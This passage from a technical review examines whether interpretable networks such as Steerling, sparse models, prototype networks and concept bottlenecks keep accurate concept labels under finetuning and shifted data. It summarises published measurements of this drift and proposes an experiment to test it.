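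The long pretraining run had a problem that the small trials had not shown. Overlap between the model's two sets of concepts stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third and peaked at about 2.7. The concepts' share of predictions rose from 62% to 85% over the whole run, so the model seemed to be getting more readable by that measure while the two sets were becoming harder to tell apart. The match between names and words peaked at nearly 4 out of 5 in the first third and ended at 3.73, although results from the small models had suggested that more text would improve it.

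Madsen and colleagues blame two training schedules. The share of masked text had become very high, and training was replacing the model's predicted concepts with correct ones less often. The model therefore had less context and had to rely more on its own predictions, and the two sets of concepts came to carry some of the same information. This explanation is plausible, but because both schedules changed over the same period, we can't tell from this run which of them mattered, or whether the length of training contributed.

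In mid-training, the team returned to a more even mix of masking levels and changed the penalty on overlap, and the overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55. The team made other changes at the same time, including adding new training text and limiting how many concepts could be active. In the smaller diffusion models, the settings used at the end of training had by themselves cut the overlap to between a third and a tenth of what it was. A change in overlap can therefore come from the training schedule as easily as from model size.

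## Legibility after finetuning and under changed data

The overlap between Steerling's named and unknown concepts rose late in pretraining, although the architecture had not changed. Finetuning raises the same problem for any readable network, because further training can change what a unit encodes while the unit and its label stay in place.

Suppose a concept unit labelled "stripes" outputs *s*, a measure of how striped an image is, and its output does not depend on *b*, a measure of how green the background is. The network is then finetuned on photographs in which green backgrounds help predict the answer. If giving *b* some weight lowers the task loss, the unit may now output *s* + 0.6*b*. A picture of an empty lawn, with *s* = 0 and *b* = 1, then gets a "stripes" value of 0.6.

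The concept loss would penalize this change, because the lawn is labeled as having no stripes. Finetuning without that loss is ordinary training from a readable starting point. The units' labels may stay accurate if the finetuning is brief or the new task uses the same concepts, but nothing in the loss keeps them accurate. A unit's label can also become wrong while its own weights stay fixed, if earlier layers change the activations it receives.

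Weight sparsity limits the connections between neurons instead of assigning names to them. If finetuning keeps the zero weights at zero, each neuron still has few connections, but the remaining weights can change enough that the neuron detects something else. The network would then be as easy to study as before, but the old explanations would be wrong.

### Steerling with its legibility losses on

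After pretraining, Steerling went through mid-training and then instruction tuning on example dialogues. Madsen and colleagues used their labelling model to assign concepts to the dialogues. During instruction tuning, they kept the concept, reconstruction and independence losses and weighted each the same as the prediction loss.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
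| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concepts' share of predictions | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between names and words, out of 5 | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

The independence loss rose by 85% during instruction tuning and ended 50% above its value after pretraining. Madsen and colleagues mistakenly call this a decrease, but they correctly conclude that the overlap increased. Part of the rise could be due to scale, because the loss would also rise by 85% if the unknown part grew by 36% and nothing else changed.

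Madsen and colleagues hypothesize that dialogue makes concepts harder to predict. Neighbouring passages in ordinary text tend to share concepts, while an assistant's reply may involve different concepts from the user's message.

The other three measures look stable, but they could miss a label that no longer fits its concept. A model that ignored the text would have almost the same concept loss, the concepts' share of predictions includes the unknown concepts, and the match between names and words doesn't depend on when a concept activates.

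During mid-training, the team gradually phased out one aid to legibility, the replacement of predicted concepts with labelled ones, and did not resume it in instruction tuning. Phasing it out during pretraining had weakened the match between concepts' names and their words in small test models, but in Steerling the match held. The match may therefore need less support to survive than to form, although steering training had also rewarded the model for using each concept's characteristic words.

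The legibility losses were off only during the four steering phases of 90 steps each. Even then, a steering loss trained the known head to activate the right concept, and a long stretch of normal training followed. The figures from the end of mid-training can't show what happened earlier.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of finetuning Steerling without these losses. Such a test would matter to people who adapt the model to their own documents, because the concept and reconstruction losses both need concept labels for the new text. Without labels, finetuning might change the hidden vectors that the known head takes as input while leaving the head itself much the same. Dropout is another risk, because when it removes the residual, the prediction loss can train a named concept to encode any information that improves prediction, as in the leaky bird classifiers.

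### How far ordinary models drift

Studies of ordinary models show how much a network can change when it is finetuned without a legibility loss. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) finetuned a separate copy of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, on each of four tasks, three with 2,000 training examples and one with 50. Chopra compared the activations before and after finetuning, then passed both through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, which represents each activation as a combination of a few of its 262,144 features. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and finetuned models at layer 22 of 26.

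| Finetuning task | Activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Activations can change in important ways and still have a high cosine similarity. If two vectors of equal length have a similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either vector. Much of the similarity can also come from a component that all activations share. Suppose the first number in every activation is 10, and the second is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, even though the feature is present in the first and absent in the second.

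Chopra identified the main directions in which finetuning had moved the activations, added a typical step along each direction to the original model's activations, and counted the features that switched on or off. Some of these features had no apparent connection to the task. This method simulates finetuning's effect one direction at a time, so it doesn't count switches in the finetuned model itself. A switch also doesn't prove that a feature's label is out of date. For example, a feature for refusals should be active more often after training on refusals. The label is wrong only if the feature no longer responds to what the label describes.

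CLIP, an image network trained to match pictures with captions, can drift much further. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of finetuning it to classify photographs. They measured the change with CKA, which compares the pattern of similarities between images and ignores rotations of the representation space. They also applied a sparse autoencoder trained on the original network.

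| Network | CKA with original | Variance unexplained | Features preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Finetuned and original weights averaged | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Penalty on changed representations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After ordinary finetuning, the old feature list was useless. Its unexplained variance was above 1, which Morelli and colleagues describe as worse than outputting zeros. CKA also fell to 0.40, and because CKA ignores rotations, this drift can't be only a change of axes. Penalizing the squared distance between the original and finetuned representations prevented almost all of the drift, but a third of the features still changed. Some of these changes may be trivial, because the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, so two features near the cutoff with values of 0.51 and 0.50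 can trade places after a tiny shift.

Morelli and colleagues therefore propose penalising the network for activating features that the original network did not use on the same image. To recognise a fire engine, the network can strengthen "ladder" and weaken "red paint", but activating a new feature raises the loss. They report that this method matches or exceeds the best existing methods on altered versions of the test photographs.

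Finetuning can also weaken concepts that the new task doesn't need. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) compared six finetuning methods on ten tasks and found that most made CLIP significantly worse at recognising concepts outside the task. But some drift is regular enough to correct. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025) recovers concepts in finetuned models by adding a shift vector to the original model's concepts.

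The penalties on drift need only a copy of the original network, not human labels. A designer without concept labels could likewise use a frozen copy of a readable network to compute the concept values for new data. *Tree of Concepts* (2026), a method for clinical prediction, does something similar with a frozen decision tree. The tree assigns each patient to a concept, and the concept loss trains the network to match these assignments. Developers can still update the head as clinical patterns change. A frozen reference keeps the labels consistent, but it also passes on any mistakes it makes on unfamiliar data.

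### Moving prototypes and refilled zeros

A prototype can become outdated even if its stored vector never changes. Suppose a ProtoPNet prototype is stored at (0.6, 0.25), the encoding of a patch from a training photograph. If finetuning changes the encoder so that it encodes the same patch as (0.9, 0.6), the squared distance between the patch and its own prototype becomes 0.21, and their similarity falls from 9.21 to 1.74. The explanation would still show the old picture. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes this prototype drift in networks that store one average vector per class. The designer could restore the match by projecting the prototypes onto real patches again, but only with the original images.

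*ICICLE* (2023) comes closest to testing part-based prototypes under finetuning. It trains a ProtoPNet-style model on a series of tasks without keeping the earlier images. Freezing the features would protect the old prototypes but make the network much less able to learn new tasks, so ICICLE penalises changes in the similarities to old prototypes. This penalty and a better starting position for new prototypes account for most of the gain in accuracy. Like Steerling's instruction tuning, the method continues to train with a legibility loss.

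There seem to be no published finetuning tests of weight-sparse transformers. Ordinary finetuning would make the zero weights nonzero, because it updates every weight. A designer could preserve the sparsity by fixing those weights at zero, or by limiting the number of nonzero weights and letting their positions change. Neither method guarantees that a known circuit would keep its function.

### Concept labels on damaged images

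Changed data can also cause errors in a network whose weights stay fixed. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three concept bottlenecks with the same frozen CLIP encoder on images with ten kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and missing pixels. DCBM takes its concepts from clusters of image crops, while the label-free and post-hoc models take theirs from phrases. The table gives percentages at the harshest level of damage, averaged over the ten kinds.

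| Model and images | Clean accuracy | Damaged accuracy | Top concept changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 70 | 27 | 91 |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 75 | 35 | 83 |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 72 | 32 | 82 |
| DCBM, birds | 76 | 16 | 100 |
| Label-free, birds | 75 | 23 | 94 |
| Post-hoc, birds | 78 | 29 | 89 |

Task accuracy and the ranking of concepts thus deteriorated together. But the ranking doesn't measure concept accuracy, because with thousands of concepts, the top one could change from "feathers" to "beak" and both could be correct.

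Zhang and colleagues locate the main damage in the concept layer, because the encoder's output on damaged images kept an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 with its output on clean images. But by the same arithmetic as for Gemma, two equally long vectors with that similarity differ by 75% of their length, so the encoder's output had already changed a great deal. A linear classifier reading this output directly was more accurate than all three bottlenecks on both clean and damaged images, so the concept layer gave no protection against the damage.

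DCBM's design made the problem worse. It converts its 2,048 concept scores into nearly equal shares that add up to 1, then divides each share by its typical spread. In a photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's share from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The division turned this into a fall from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model classified the bird as an egret. A monitor that tracked only the overall size of the list of shares would miss such failures, because the shares always add up to 1 and the length of the vector they form changed by less than 0.1% even at the harshest level.

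Some concepts were much more stable than others. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the head using only the most stable ones, accuracy on moderately damaged images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Using the same number of randomly chosen concepts never helped. The gains are useful but small compared with the accuracy lost to the damage.

### When corrections still help

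Interventions can remain useful even when concept predictions fail. Once a person has corrected every concept in a bottleneck without a side channel, the head gets the same input for a noisy image as for a clean one. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* confirmed that ordinary bottlenecks then reach the same accuracy on both. Corrections can therefore add more accuracy on noisy images, where accuracy starts lower.

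Models that let extra information through lose this guarantee. On the bird photographs with only a quarter of the concepts, a concept embedding model identified 74.4% of the clean images, compared with 56.5% for an ordinary bottleneck. But noise also distorts the extra information in the model's vectors, and correcting the concepts doesn't remove that distortion. Even with all concepts corrected, the model was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, an effect the paper calls leakage poisoning.

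Its remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector plus a part that depends on the image. It multiplies the image-dependent part by 1 − *H*, where *H* is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. This keeps 53% of that part at a predicted probability of 0.9 and none of it at 0.5. On noisy animal photographs with an incomplete concept list, corrections made MixCEM up to about 48 percentage points more accurate than the concept embedding model. The method relies on the network being uncertain about unfamiliar images, so a confident but wrong concept prediction would keep most of the image-dependent part.

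The form of the head also matters. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) tested models with inputs that were half noise, on tasks where a known rule connects the concepts to the answer. Supplying the true concepts restored performance when the head's form was close to that rule.

Correcting a bottleneck's concepts cannot help when every concept is already right but its relation to the answer has changed. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, tested this with waterbirds and landbirds whose usual backgrounds were swapped after training. The accuracy of a post-hoc bottleneck fell from 97.8% to 32.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while a direct classifier on the same features fell from 97.4% to 54.1%. The bottleneck's concept list contained no bird parts that could have helped, so it relied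 on concepts such as land and water. Correctly marking the background as land would therefore have reinforced the error.

### Adapting the concept layer

Choi and colleagues' method, CONDA, adapts a bottleneck using unlabelled test images. It first predicts each image's class with two other classifiers built on the same encoder. Then it moves the concept vectors so that each class has concept values like those in training, adjusts the head, and adds a few new concepts.

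The first step makes sense for noise, because a noisy picture of a frog should have the same concepts as a clean one. When backgrounds are swapped, the step wrongly rewards a high "water" value for a waterbird standing on land, because waterbirds had high "water" values in training. It had little effect in that case, and most of the improvement came from the other two steps.

CONDA raised the bottleneck's accuracy on the swapped backgrounds from 32.0% to 60.7%, about the same as one of the classifiers that supplied its guesses (61.1%). Afterwards, land concepts counted in favour of "waterbird", which Choi and colleagues consider a sensible adjustment to the new data. The new weighting does describe what the head now uses, but the habitat still influences the answer, and another change of background could make the model fail again. The five new concepts are more promising, since an automatic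 labelling method gave three of them the names "feathers", "wings" and "beak".

Removing a misleading concept doesn't necessarily fix the model either. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) used training photographs in which beds usually appeared with cats and test photographs in which they appeared with dogs. When the researchers set the "cat" concept to zero, a linear bottleneck recognised none of the beds, while a bottleneck that combined concepts nonlinearly still recognised 82% of them.

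Other methods do not change the concept detectors. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He et al., 2025) amplifies useful concepts that respond too weakly to unfamiliar medical images and masks confusing ones that activate by mistake. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou et al., 2025) uses a second network to generate the head's weights from descriptions of the concepts, so a designer can replace the entire concept list without retraining the whole model. These methods keep the concept layer usable, but checking whether its names are still accurate requires comparing its outputs with correct concept labels.

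### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would finetune readable networks with and without their legibility constraints. It could use a small version of Steerling and one of the sparse Python models in which Gao and colleagues explained circuits for quotation marks and brackets. Researchers would train four copies of each model, two on the original data and two on new data, and keep the constraints on for only one copy in each pair. Comparing the two copies trained on the original data would show the effect of dropping the constraints, and comparing the other two would show how much the new task adds. A dense model with the same initial loss, finetuned on the same data, would be the baseline.

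The new data should test the old explanations. Rust code would do this for the quotation circuit, because a single quotation mark in Rust can introduce a type of label that has no closing mark. The researchers should also compare copies that have improved equally on the new task, since a network that has learned little will probably have drifted little.

Researchers would need to record every label and circuit before finetuning, then test them, unchanged, on new text from both datasets. For named concepts, they would measure accuracy against human labels, the effect of corrections, and the loss from removing a concept where it applies and where it doesn't. For circuits, they would repeat the ablations and check whether the old explanation still predicts specific errors, such as closing a long nested list with too few brackets.

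Finally, they would search the finetuned networks for new explanations. If the sparse model's circuits were still about a sixteenth the size of the dense model's but the old explanations failed, the network would still be readable, but people would have to study it again after each round of finetuning. If the old labels stayed accurate after finetuning without the constraints, the structure from the original training would be enough to preserve them. If they stayed accurate only when the constraints were kept on, anyone who finetuned the network without the constraints would have to treat its labels as out of date.
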